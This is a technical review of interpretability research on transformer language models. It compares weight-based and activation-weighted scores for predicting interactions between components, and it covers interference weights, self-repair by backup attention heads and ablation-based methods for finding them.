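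Idle connections seem to be common. Anthropic researchers studied the features of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from 2024. Features are directions in the model's activations that each represent something recognisable, such as Hebrew text. According to Turner, Wu and Batson in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), many of the virtual weights joined two features that were never active together in millions of tokens. At the time, the researchers suspected that these connections did nothing useful but could not confirm it.

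### Interference weights

A network can represent more features than its stream has dimensions, provided that few are active at once. Researchers call this superposition. A stream with 768 dimensions can have at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, so if it holds thousands of features, some of them must overlap. Two unrelated features can then have a sizeable virtual weight between them, called an interference weight, that doesn't help the network perform its task.

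Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied the problem in a network small enough for the right answer to be known. The network receives 100 features, squeezes them into 20 dimensions, and tries to reproduce them:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each feature is active on 2% of inputs. The matrix $W^\top W$ holds the virtual weights. Ideally each feature would connect only to itself, so only the 100 diagonal entries out of 10,000 are needed. But the matrix has rank at most 20, so its off-diagonal entries can all be zero only if the network leaves out at least 80 of the features. If it represents more than 20, some of them must interfere with each other.

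Olah and colleagues then trained the same network from a different random initialization. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In principle, comparing the two networks identifies interference without a threshold on weight size, but it requires training the model twice and matching features between the two.

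In this first network, the useful weights are also the large ones, so a size threshold would have picked them out. Olah and colleagues therefore built a harder one, in which 128 features pass through 16 dimensions and the network is trained to reproduce a random pattern of connections between them. Here useful weights and interference weights overlap in size, so no threshold separates them. They had searched for settings that produce this overlap because they had seen it in a one-layer language model in 2023. The toy model therefore shows how the overlap can arise, but not how common it is.

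A third network in the same note is the most relevant to forecasting. It has two sets of 100 features, and features from different sets never appear on the same input. The weights between the sets varied more than those within each set, and some of the between-set weights were very large and negative. This is probably because overlap between features that never appear together does not hurt the network's performance, so training does not remove it. Ranking these connections by size would therefore put some that no input ever uses near the top. Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat all of this as preliminary, like remarks at a lab meeting.

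Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, derive a related result for sparse autoencoders, which are networks that researchers train to break activations into features. Take the simplest design, in which each feature reads and writes along the same unit direction $d_i$, so that its activation is $z_i = d_i^\top x$. Suppose two features are active, and the autoencoder reconstructs $x$ as well as those two directions allow. The remaining error is then perpendicular to both, so

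$$z_i = d_i^\top (z_i d_i + z_j d_j) = z_i + (d_i^\top d_j)\, z_j.$$

This is possible only if $d_i^\top d_j = 0$. Features that fire together are therefore pushed towards being perpendicular, while those that never do can overlap. In experiments on activations from the small model Pythia-160M, constrained designs selectively reduced overlap among features that fire together. Designs with more freedom, such as separate directions for reading and writing, let some of that overlap remain. The result is about the autoencoder, not the underlying language model, but together with the third toy network it is a reason to distrust large overlaps on their own.

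### Effect on outputs and effect on loss

Turner and colleagues looked for interference weights in a trained transformer. To keep the analysis exact, they used a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters and no normalisation, so that every path through it is a fixed product of matrices. They replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder, a substitute trained to reproduce the layer's output from 4,096 features that are easier to interpret, and included the transcoder's remaining error as a correction. Written out in full, the model has about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits.

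They measured each weight in two ways. Effectiveness is the size of the weight's effect on the model's output probabilities. It approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the outputs with and without the weight. For a weight $w$ that runs from a source with activation $s$ to the logit of token $j$, which the model gives probability $p_j$, the formula is

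$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\right].$$

The average covers about 537 million tokens of text. A large weight can have a score close to zero if its source is rarely active, or if token $j$ is never plausible when the source is active.

Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when the weight is ablated, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. For the same kind of weight, the change in loss on a single token is

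$$\Delta\ell = \log\!\left(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\right) + sw \cdot [\,j \text{ is the correct token}\,],$$

where the bracket equals 1 if $j$ is correct and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a weight adds 1 to the logit of a token to which the model gives a probability of 0.3. Ablating the weight raises the loss by 0.79 if that token is correct and lowers it by 0.21 if it is wrong. The weight therefore helps on average if the token is correct in more than 21% of such cases. Its effectiveness is 0.105 whether the token is correct or not, because effectiveness has no sign. For a token with a probability of 0.001, the same weight has an effectiveness of only 0.0005.

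One example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which the model completes with "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any logit is the one to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight's effectiveness is about a thousand times smaller than that of the most effective weights from "IN", and any effect it has is harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves "utions" down the list and "E" up to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often than "E" does.

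Raw weights are misleading for some features but not others. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights already point to sensible continuations, and sorting by effectiveness barely changes their order. For a feature that responds to word endings in European languages, mainly French, the largest weights point to Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves the Arabic weights down but leaves other harmful weights mixed in with the helpful ones.

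A subtler case is a feature that responds to newlines in computer code, although its largest positive inputs come from token positions, which suggests that it tracks position in the text. Position reaches the feature both directly and through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel. Across 271 contexts, their sum was close to constant and supplied at most about 30% of the input needed for the feature to fire. The most effective weights come from the newline token and from other whitespace tokens, whose negative weights keep the feature from firing on them. A list of the weights into the feature would not have revealed the cancellation, because the contribution through attention depends on where the heads attend.

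Turner and colleagues sampled 1,111 weights from across the whole model and found that the most effective ones were all helpful. In every family of connections, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as the most effective harmful one. At moderate effectiveness, helpful and harmful weights were mixed. They then removed weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text they had not used to score the weights. Removing 70% of the weights raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. Ranking the weights by size instead led to a much higher loss at every level of pruning.

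In this comparison on held-out text, adding activations to the weight-based score clearly helps. But the result comes from a single tiny model with one layer, where no signal passes through a chain of several components. Filtering also left a long list of connections. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take 2.43% of the virtual weights, or about 8 million, which is more than the number of parameters in the original model. They suspect that a better choice of features would shorten the list more than a better score would.

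Helpfulness is measured by ablation, which would have taken too much compute to do for every weight, even in this model. Effectiveness can be computed for every weight in one pass over the text, so it can be used to predict helpfulness.

### Weighting a connection by its use

Several groups have arrived at nearly the same score. They use the weights to measure how well two directions line up, use the activations to measure how much the two components are active together, and multiply the two numbers. The composition score includes only the measurement from the weights.

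Anthropic's 2025 work on circuit tracing used expected residual attribution, which reweights each virtual weight by how often and how strongly the two components it connects are active together. A target-weighted variant counts effects more when the target is strongly active. Turner and colleagues found that a version of expected attribution gives results similar to those from effectiveness, and they advise against attaching much importance to the change from one to the other.

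Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, apply the idea to pieces of weight matrices. Their method splits each matrix into components that each read along one direction $v$ and write along one direction $u$. For an earlier component 1 and a later component 2, the score is

$$\text{Interact}(1,2) = \mathbb{E}\left[g_2\, e_1\right]\, \langle u_1, v_2 \rangle,$$

where the angle brackets stand for the dot product, $g_2$ is 1 when component 2 is active and 0 when it is not, and $e_1$ is the strength with which component 1 writes.

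Costa and Tolooshams call their version effective interference and split it into three factors:

$$I_{ij} = (d_i^\top d_j)\, \mathbb{E}[z_i z_j] = \rho_{ij}\, \pi_{ij}\, M_{ij}.$$

Here $\rho_{ij}$ is the overlap between the two directions, $\pi_{ij}$ is the share of inputs on which both features are active, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their activations on those inputs. The formula applies to two features in the same autoencoder, at one point in the network. This $I$, which is different from the joint-effect interaction, measures how much the two features' contributions reinforce or cancel each other in the reconstruction, so it does not show that one feature feeds into the other. A positive value also doesn't mean that the overlap is useful.

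| Score | Factor from the weights | Factor from the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Expected residual attribution | virtual weight | co-activation statistic |
| Read-write score | $\langle u_1, v_2\rangle$ | $\mathbb{E}[g_2 e_1]$ |
| Effective interference | $d_i^\top d_j$ | $\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]$ |
| Effectiveness, for a weight into a logit | $w^2$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}[s^2 p_j(1-p_j)]$ |

Accounting for how often two components fire together can change which connections rank as strongest. Suppose every activation is either 0 or 1. One pair of components has an alignment of 0.3 and fires together on 1 token in 10,000, so its score is $0.3 \times 0.0001 = 0.00003$. Another pair has an alignment of 0.05 and fires together on 1 token in 20, so its score is $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025$. The first connection is six times stronger by weights alone, but the second is about 83 times stronger when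 the score includes how often each pair fires together.

Which ranking is better depends on what the forecast is for. If the aim is to predict the average damage over ordinary text, the frequent pair should rank higher. But when the rare pair fires, on one token in 10,000, its signal is six times the size of the frequent pair's. If the behaviour of interest happens on exactly those tokens, averaging over a general corpus hides the connection that matters. Costa and Tolooshams report the three factors separately because frequent weak overlaps and rare strong ones can have the same product.

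The average can mislead in other ways. If component 1 writes $+1$ half the time and $-1$ half the time while component 2 is active, $\mathbb{E}[g_2 e_1]$ is zero, even though the connection carries a signal on each of those tokens. A component that writes the same value on every input gets a high score whenever the component that reads from it is active, even though mean-ablating it would change nothing. A score built on raw averages is closer to zero ablation than to mean ablation.

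Inhibition is a harder problem because it breaks the rule that both components must be active. If component 1 always succeeds in switching component 2 off, the two never fire together, so their co-activation score is zero because the connection works. Turner and colleagues found this problem in their own model. For weights into features, they therefore calculate whether the feature would have switched on without the weight, which accounts for inhibition. This calculation still takes little compute, but it is already a small simulated intervention.

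Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components and used the read-write score to trace the indirect-object circuit. One component of duplicate-token head 3.0 and one of induction head 5.5 ranked among the strongest inputs to the values of inhibition head 8.6, which agrees with the known circuit. When they removed a pair of query and key components inside head 8.6 from the weights, the head's characteristic attention pattern largely disappeared. This edit tests a connection within one head, for which they use a different formula. The evidence for the links between heads comes from gradient-based estimates and behavioural probes. Because the circuit was already known, the case study shows that the score can recover a documented connection, but not how many false connections it would rank as highly.

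Cao and colleagues also argue for using activations because many different sets of components can add up to the same weight matrix, and the matrix alone gives no basis for choosing among them. Recorded activations show which directions carry information when the model runs, which helps researchers choose a set of components before scoring the connections between them.

### Attention with and without data

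The clearest side-by-side comparison of the two kinds of score is in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, from the interpretability company Goodfire. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into pieces that each read along a vector $V$ and write along a vector $U$. They then asked which query pieces interact with which key pieces to determine where a head attends.

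On a given prompt, a query piece and a key piece contribute

$$(\varphi_t \cdot V_Q)\,\left(U_Q^\top R_\tau\, U_K\right)\,(\varphi_{t'} \cdot V_K)$$

to a head's score for looking from position $t$ to position $t'$. Here $\varphi$ is the activation that each piece reads, and $R_\tau$ is a rotation that depends on the distance $\tau$ between the two positions. This is the data-dependent metric. Adding it up over all the pairs gives back the head's attention score, so a researcher can take one pair out of the sum and see how the pattern changes.

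The static metric keeps the middle factor and replaces the two activations with constants:

$$\sigma_Q \|V_Q\|\,\left(U_Q^\top R_\tau\, U_K\right)\,\|V_K\|\, \sigma_K.$$

The norms put all pieces on the same scale, and $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_K$ are signs, either $+1$ or $-1$. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that even this static metric uses some data, because the signs come from the average activation of each piece on tokens where it matters. The metric needs the signs to determine whether a pair increases or decreases attention. Ahmad and colleagues' wiring alignment did not use this information, and could not distinguish couplings that strengthen a signal from couplings that oppose it.

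The static metric also avoids the problem that rotated queries and keys caused for Merullo and colleagues. It gives each pair of pieces a separate value for each distance between positions. The same pair can increase attention to nearby tokens and have a weak or opposite effect on distant ones.

For some behaviours the static metric is nearly sufficient. One query piece and one key piece interact strongly at short distances in several heads of the same layer. The query piece is needed on 96.7% of tokens and the key piece on 99.8%, so knowing when they are active adds little. Bushnaq and colleagues inferred that the pair directs attention to recent tokens, then tested this by ablation. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly, while removing other query pieces had no distinguishable effect.

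The same query piece also interacts with a key piece that responds to punctuation, brackets and newlines, along with some common words. The model needs this key piece on only 16% of tokens. The weights give the strength of the interaction at each distance, which is greater further back, but they don't show which prompts contain a suitable token at a given distance. On actual prompts, the data-dependent metric showed the pair drawing attention to earlier full stops, commas and line breaks.

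In another case, a query piece is strongly active on most verbs such as "is", "was" and "seems", but it usually matters only when a word such as "it" or "there" comes just before the verb, as in "it is unusual". In "the challenge is enormous", the piece is active but makes little difference. One of the key pieces it works with helps to detect "it" followed by such a verb. The product of the pair's static strength and the activity of each piece can predict when the interaction matters, while the static strength or the query piece's activity alone would not.

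In these case studies, Bushnaq and colleagues use the static metric to find candidates and the data-dependent metric to see what those candidates do. This is a sensible way to use the two metrics, but it leaves open how much better the data-dependent one would be at predicting the results of ablations.

### A test by knockout

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) compares data-dependent scores with measured damage on a larger scale. It scores how strongly each component affects later ones. For an attention head, the score is the standard deviation, across positions, of the earlier component's contribution to the head's raw attention score. Only the spread matters, because adding the same constant to every raw attention score doesn't change the softmax output. For an MLP layer, the score is the length of $c\,W_{\text{up}}$, where $c$ is the earlier component's output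 vector and $W_{\text{up}}$ is the layer's input matrix.

They calculated these scores on 1,000 sentences and summed them for each component, once over all later heads and once over all later MLP layers. Then they knocked out one component at a time by subtracting its output from the inputs to either the later heads or the later MLP layers, leaving everything else unchanged. They measured the damage as the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, on 200 other sentences.

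The table gives the rank correlation between score and damage, averaged over layers. The correlation was calculated separately for each layer so that all the components in a comparison have the same set of readers.

| Model | Knockouts | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 56 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 116 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 116 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 156 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
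| Pythia-6.9B | 156 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

Each layer contributed only five components, so a single layer's correlation means little, but each model's average across layers is much more reliable. If the rankings in Pythia-6.9B were random, its average would typically be within about 0.1 of zero. The result is also consistent across models that differ in size by a factor of 40. However, the test makes the score look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers chose five components spread across the range of scores, and well-separated components are easier to rank than randomly chosen ones.

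A more serious concern is that the score may mostly reflect the size of each component's output. If the vector $c$ doubles in length, both scores double, and subtracting a longer vector from the stream will generally do more damage regardless of what the later components read. The paper reports no comparison with the length of $c$ alone. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of the 0.86 and 0.90 comes from the match between writer and readers. Comparing components within a layer doesn't solve this, because their outputs also differ in size.

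The test also measures only part of what "interaction" suggests. Each score sums over all the later components that read a component's output, so a high correlation shows that the score identifies components whose output matters somewhere downstream, but not which pairs are connected. The knockouts remove one component at a time, so they test communication between components but not their joint effects.

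The same paper documents a case in which components contribute strongly without being causally important. It also traces a model's output backwards and divides the credit among the components that contributed to it. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, heads in the first layer received a large share of the credit on every prompt. To test whether that credit was related to the task, the researchers used matched prompts in which no name is repeated. Among the inputs to the inhibition heads, the share of credit going to duplicate-token head 3.0 fell from 4.39% to 0.21%, and the share going to induction head 5.5 fell from 3.01% to 0.25%. The strongest first-layer heads still appeared in every analysis. They behave like the constant writer described earlier, whose output is always present and always in use but carries no information about the input. A forecast for a particular task therefore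 needs activations from prompts both with and without that task.

### Structure in the data that the network does not use

The main objection to using activations is that they reflect the data as well as the network. For example, legal documents contain both section numbers and the word "shall", so features for the two will often be active together. A co-activation statistic would be high for these features even if the network never combined them.

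Data-weighted scores multiply co-activation by alignment, so an association drops out if no later component reads the signal, because the alignment is then zero. This defence is only partial, since superposition means that alignments are rarely exactly zero. The frequent pair in the worked example had an alignment of 0.05, hardly above the chance level of 0.036 in GPT-2 small, and it still outscored the rare pair. Its weight could easily be interference between two features that often co-activate in the data. Although weighting by use removes interference between features that never co-activate, it raises the scores of interference weights between features that often do.

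One reply is to measure use at the output. Effectiveness counts an association between two internal features only if the weight changes the model's output probabilities. In the one-layer model, this was enough to ensure that the weights at the very top of the ranking were all helpful. It did not separate helpful weights from harmful ones in the middle of the range, where a weight can affect the output and still be interference. Separating those requires ablating them and measuring the change in loss.

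The objection also applies to the choice of components. Suppose a network represents a text's language and subject separately, and later layers use them separately. An autoencoder trained to use few features at a time may instead learn combinations such as "French legal text" and "English medical text", because one feature is then active instead of two. These combinations describe the data well, but the network doesn't use them as units, and virtual weights between them would make a simple computation look complicated. Predicting interactions from activation similarity has the same problem.

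Researchers have responded by using the network's own computation to choose components. Cao and colleagues require their components to reproduce the weight matrix's output as well as the activations. This ties each component to something the matrix does, but it treats all of the matrix's output as equally important, whether or not a later layer uses it. Bushnaq and colleagues train their decomposition partly on the model's final output under ablation. This test is stricter because a component counts as necessary only if removing it makes the output worse. However, Cao and colleagues found that this approach gave much less interpretable components than their own in two larger models, so the stricter test may be harder to use on larger models, where it is most needed.

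Effectiveness scores depend on the corpus, whichever components are used. Suppose two features fire together once in a billion tokens. The sample of 537 million tokens used to calculate effectiveness will probably contain no such case, in which case the score for that connection will be zero. This error is harmless when predicting average behaviour on similar text, but it may matter for unusual inputs, particularly if someone is choosing them. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. If that is right, an attacker would try to activate features together that rarely fire together in ordinary text, and the connections to check are those that an average over ordinary text discounts most heavily.

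## The case that only intervention shows an interaction

The data-weighted scores use recordings of the intact network. These recordings contain none of the three damages in the formula for the joint-effect interaction $I(A,B)$, which are measured with parts of the network missing. A component may do almost nothing until another fails and then take over, in which case its ordinary behaviour is a poor guide to the interaction.

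People who hold this third position accept that the weights determine what an ablated network will do, since anyone can run it and find out. But a prediction is useful only if it takes less computation than the ablations it replaces, and they expect any such prediction based on the intact network to miss interactions that matter.

### Self-repair

The main evidence is self-repair. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated one layer of Chinchilla 7B, a language model, other layers made up for part of the damage. They called this the Hydra effect. The best-documented case among single attention heads is in the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, where researchers found eight backup name movers that contribute little until someone ablates the circuit's three name movers.

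Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They used zero ablation and the usual score for this task, the gap between the two names' logits, which is 2.57 in the intact model.

| Heads ablated | Sum of single damages | Joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating all eleven heads together does almost twice the damage expected from adding up the single ablations. Each group is slightly sub-additive on its own, so the super-additivity comes from the interaction between the groups. That interaction is $1.30 - 0.28 - 0.30 = 0.72$, more than half of the joint damage. Gong and colleagues report that random sets of eleven heads are roughly additive, but give no figure for them.

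They also measured how much each group writes directly towards the right name and away from the wrong one. Ablating the name movers removed a direct contribution of 2.52 from the score. The backups' contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and the other 133 heads' from −0.77 to 0.39. The documented backups therefore supply only about half of the repair. The rest comes from heads whose net contribution had favoured the wrong name, which fits Ahmad and colleagues' interpretation of self-repair as an opposition already present in the intact model.

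### What measurements of the intact network can miss

Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are invisible to a whole class of measurements. A simplified version of their example has a primary path in state $q$, which is 1 when the path works and 0 when it is ablated, and a backup with activation $a_b = 1$. The score is

$$q + (1-q)\,a_b.$$

While the primary path works, the backup's activation is multiplied by zero, so ablating the backup changes nothing and the gradient of the score with respect to its activation is zero. An irrelevant component that does not appear in the formula but has the same activation would also have the same gradient and single-ablation effect. Any method that uses only those three quantities must therefore rank the two components equally. But if the primary path is ablated first, ablating the backup lowers the score from 1 to 0, while ablating the irrelevant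 component still does nothing.

The proof applies only to measurements of one component at a time. The interaction is visible in the formula, where the term $-q\,a_b$ couples the path to the backup. The mixed second derivative of the score with respect to $q$ and $a_b$ is $-1$, even when the path is working. The theorem therefore rules out finding backups by ranking components on their individual importance, but leaves open forecasting from the weights or from measurements of pairs in the intact network.

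The real backups are also less dormant than the one in the proof. Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' output in four equal steps and measured the average damage from ablating one backup at each step. The damage was 0.047 in the intact model, then 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104, the last with the name movers fully ablated. The backups therefore matter a little from the start, and their importance grows almost evenly as the name movers weaken. A researcher who had weakened the name movers by only a quarter could have extrapolated the rest quite accurately. That is still an intervention, but much milder than a full ablation.

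### Looking for backups by ablating twice

Conditional co-ablation, the method that gives the paper its name, starts from a set of heads that the researcher already considers important, here the three name movers:

1. Ablate each other head alone and record how far the logits move.
2. Ablate the whole starting set at once.
3. With that set still ablated, ablate each other head again and record how far the logits move this time.
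4. Rank the heads by how much the second movement exceeds the first.

The size of a movement is its squared length, weighted by the model's output probabilities. If only one token's logit changes, this size is exactly twice the effectiveness measure that Turner and colleagues used for virtual weights.

Comparing the two conditions captures interactions of every order. In terms of damage, for a head $u$ and a starting set $S$,

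$$D(S \cup \{u\}) - D(S) - D(u) = \sum_{\emptyset \neq R \subseteq S} I(R \cup \{u\}).$$

The left side needs two ablations for each candidate, plus one for the starting set. The right side is the sum of every interaction that links $u$ to the set, including triples and larger groups. The separate terms can't be recovered from this sum, and terms of opposite sign can cancel. Gong and colleagues apply the same identity to the logits and then compare the sizes of the two movements, so their score depends on the sum but doesn't equal it. With 141 candidates and three name movers, the method takes 283 runs over the prompts, while measuring each pair separately would take 567.

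They judged the ranking by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head that isn't a backup. A random ranking would score 0.5. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating them alone scored 0.603, and the best gradient-based score from the intact model gave 0.665. Ranking heads by their effect after the name movers were removed, without subtracting their effect in the intact model, scored 0.758. Despite conditional co-ablation's high AUC, only four of the eight backups were in its first eight places and about six were in its first twenty.

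Two controls rule out simple explanations. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that matched the name movers in depth, damage and effect on the output. The method scored only about 0.40 when it started from the 16 best matches, so general disruption doesn't expose the backups. Rushing and Nanda had attributed part of self-repair to the rescaling in layer normalisation in 2024, so Gong and colleagues also held that scale at its values in the intact model. The backups kept about 80% of their growth, and the AUC rose to 0.983.

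They also tested whether the heads they found carry out the repair. With the name movers ablated, they held the eight top-ranked heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that these heads could not respond to the ablation. The score fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads, although the result for random heads varied widely.

### Measurements of the intact network that do find the backups

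Two of the paper's comparisons weaken the claim that only intervention can find these backups. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely the size of their output rises and falls with that of the name movers, using only the intact model. This co-activation score reached an AUC of 0.93, almost as high as that of conditional co-ablation. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend to the correct name from the last position reached an AUC of 0.96.

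Part of that success comes from depth, because all eight backups and the name movers are in the last three layers, so a score that favours late heads will rank them highly. Among the heads in those layers alone, co-activation falls to 0.776 and attention to the name falls to 0.788, while conditional co-ablation still scores 0.909. The attention score also depends on knowing what a name mover does.

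Co-activation predicted the joint ablation worse than random selection did. Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers together with each method's top eight heads, and compared the result with ablating the name movers and the documented backups. The scores differed by an average of 1.79 for co-activation, 1.24 for random heads and 0.99 for conditional co-ablation. Even 0.99 is large relative to the joint damage of 1.30, so none of these selections closely reproduces the effect of removing the documented backups.

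The documented labels may also favour the ablation method, because researchers first identified these backups by ablating the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore assembled a second set of five backups using only the intact model. On this set, conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 and single ablation scored 0.444, slightly worse than chance. Co-activation, which is recorded without ablating anything, still scored 0.955.

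Outside this circuit, the evidence for the method is weaker. In twelve tests on GPT-2 small (four starting sets with three prompt templates each), the score's rank correlation with measured repair was positive in eleven but averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, the researchers ablated four induction heads plus ten more chosen by each method. The ten chosen by conditional co-ablation always increased the damage more than random heads did, and the joint damage averaged 6.7 times that of the random choice. For a gradient-based score from the intact model, the average was 6.9. Conditional co-ablation caused more damage than the gradient-based score in five of the eight models, but the extra ablations it requires gave no advantage on average.

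### Testing clusters of co-active heads

If heads that are active together formed working units, a researcher could find those units from recordings and skip most of the ablations. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, tested this on three language models with what Xu calls a closure test:

1. Run the model on 2,000 examples. For each head, record the largest attention weight it gives to any position when the model makes its prediction.
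2. Mark the head as "on" for the half of the examples in which this number is above the head's own median.
3. Fit a statistical model that predicts each head's state from the states of all the others, which gives every pair of heads a coupling strength.
4. Group the heads by coupling strength and pick one cluster that is well separated from the rest.
5. Zero-ablate the cluster, and compare the damage with that from five random sets of the same number of heads.

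The fourth step also uses known head types, such as previous-token heads, to choose the number of clusters and the cluster to test, so the method relies more on prior knowledge than clustering alone would. In the table, a positive change means ablation made the model's predictions worse.

| Model and text | Heads in cluster | Change in loss, cluster | Change in loss, random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
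| OLMo 1B, synthetic | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 |
| Pythia 1B, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 |
| OLMo 1B, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 |
| Pythia 1B, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 |
| OLMoE, natural, same routing group | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 |
| OLMoE, natural, other examples | 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 |

All four clusters in OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B passed, although Xu calls the Pythia result weak. On natural text, Pythia's loss barely changed, but its accuracy fell from 27.9% to 21.1% and the correct token's logit fell by 3.0, so someone who measured only the loss could have missed the effect.

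OLMoE-1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token through a few of the 64 MLPs in a layer. Xu's first attempt at clustering the model's attention heads on natural text found no structure. Xu then sorted the examples into four groups by their routing and clustered the heads within each group. In the best group, the clusters agreed with the known head types at 0.191, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was 3.05 standard deviations above the average for random groupings, 0.085. But when Xu ablated a cluster of 22 heads found in this group, the loss fell, and it fell more on examples from outside the group.

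This is a useful warning, because the statistical pattern was real but did not identify heads that the model needed. But the 3.05 applies to the grouping as a whole, and only two of the 22 heads in the ablated cluster had a known type, so the two results are not quite about the same thing. The ablation result is also mixed. Within the routing group, the correct token's logit fell by 1.52, which counts as damage by Xu's own criteria. On the other examples, the intact model was already predicting badly, with a loss of 7.65 nats, and ablating random heads helped there too.

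The closure test also does not measure interactions directly. It compares the damage from ablating a cluster with the damage from ablating random sets, but not with the sum of the damages from ablating the cluster's heads one at a time. Ten heads that each matter but don't interact would pass. The test therefore shows only whether co-activation can find important groups of heads, not whether it can find interacting ones.

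Xu also compared activity with importance during training and found that each could appear without the other. Early in OLMo's training, the heads that would later attend to the first token did not yet do so, but ablating them already hurt accuracy far more than ablating random heads. Early in Pythia's training, the previous-token heads already had a clear attention pattern, but ablating them did no damage.

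### Every subset of ten heads

With few enough components, researchers can measure every combination. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) chose ten heads from the indirect-object circuit and ran GPT-2 small with each of the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ subsets intact and the rest of the ten mean-ablated. They left the other 134 heads intact throughout. The whole experiment, with five samples of prompts, took about 21 minutes on one processor.

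For each head, there are 512 combinations of the other nine. Let $V(K)$ be the score when the heads in $K$ are intact, and let

$$g_i(K) = V(K \cup \{i\}) - V(K)$$

be the gain from restoring head $i$ to that combination. Aghilar and colleagues split the largest gain into three parts:

$$\max_K g_i(K) = \underbrace{\min_K g_i(K)}_{\text{unique}} + \underbrace{g_i(\emptyset) - \min_K g_i(K)}_{\text{redundant}} + \underbrace{\max_K g_i(K) - g_i(\emptyset)}_{\text{synergistic}}.$$

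The unique part is the smallest gain the head adds in any combination with other heads. The redundant part is the most that other heads can reduce the gain it gives alone, and the synergistic part is the most they can increase it.

| Head | Gain when restored alone | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover 9.9 | −0.052 | −0.271 | 0.219 | 0.586 |
| Name mover 10.0 | −0.235 | −0.245 | 0.010 | 1.018 |
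| Previous-token head 4.11 | −0.020 | −0.041 | 0.021 | 0.461 |
| Name mover 9.6 | 0.153 | −1.214 | 1.368 | 0.038 |
| Inhibition head 8.6 | 0.467 | 0.320 | 0.147 | 1.348 |

Testing heads one at a time misses heads 9.9, 10.0 and 4.11. Restoring head 10.0 alone lowers the score by 0.235, so it looks harmful, but in the best combination it raises the score by 0.783. A name mover cannot copy the right name if the heads that direct its attention are ablated.

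The solo gain, which Aghilar and colleagues describe as the usual single-head patching score, measures the effect of restoring one head while the other nine are ablated. This differs from ablating one head in an intact model. The table therefore shows that single restorations miss these heads, but it does not test single removals. Gong and colleagues measured single removals for the three name movers and found that the separate damages add up to only 0.30.

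The redundant and synergistic parts cannot be negative, because each is the distance from the solo gain to an extreme. Adding heads to the experiment adds combinations where an extreme could occur. A large synergistic part shows that some combination makes the head valuable, but that combination may be far from any state the intact model enters.

For each pair of heads, the researchers measured how much more the two contribute together than the sum of their separate contributions, in each of the 256 combinations of the other eight heads. A positive value means each head depends on the other, so the damage from removing them is sub-additive. A negative value means they can replace each other, so the damage is super-additive. The researchers kept the largest positive and largest negative value for each pair. Induction head 5.5 and the inhibition heads were almost purely cooperative, averaging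 0.383 for cooperation and 0.003 for replacement. Head 5.5 and duplicate-token head 3.0 were pure replacements for each other, with 0.226 for replacement and no cooperation.

Both signs follow from the known circuit. Heads 5.5 and 3.0 supply the inhibition heads with similar information, so either can replace the other, while an inhibition head is of little use without that information. Someone who knew the connections between heads could have predicted these signs, but not the sizes of the interactions. The simpler rule that heads with the same role replace each other is less accurate. The paper's figures show more cooperation than replacement among both the inhibition heads (0.200 against 0.039) and the name movers (0.272 against 0.165), although it describes such pairs as mainly redundant.

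### What measurement costs

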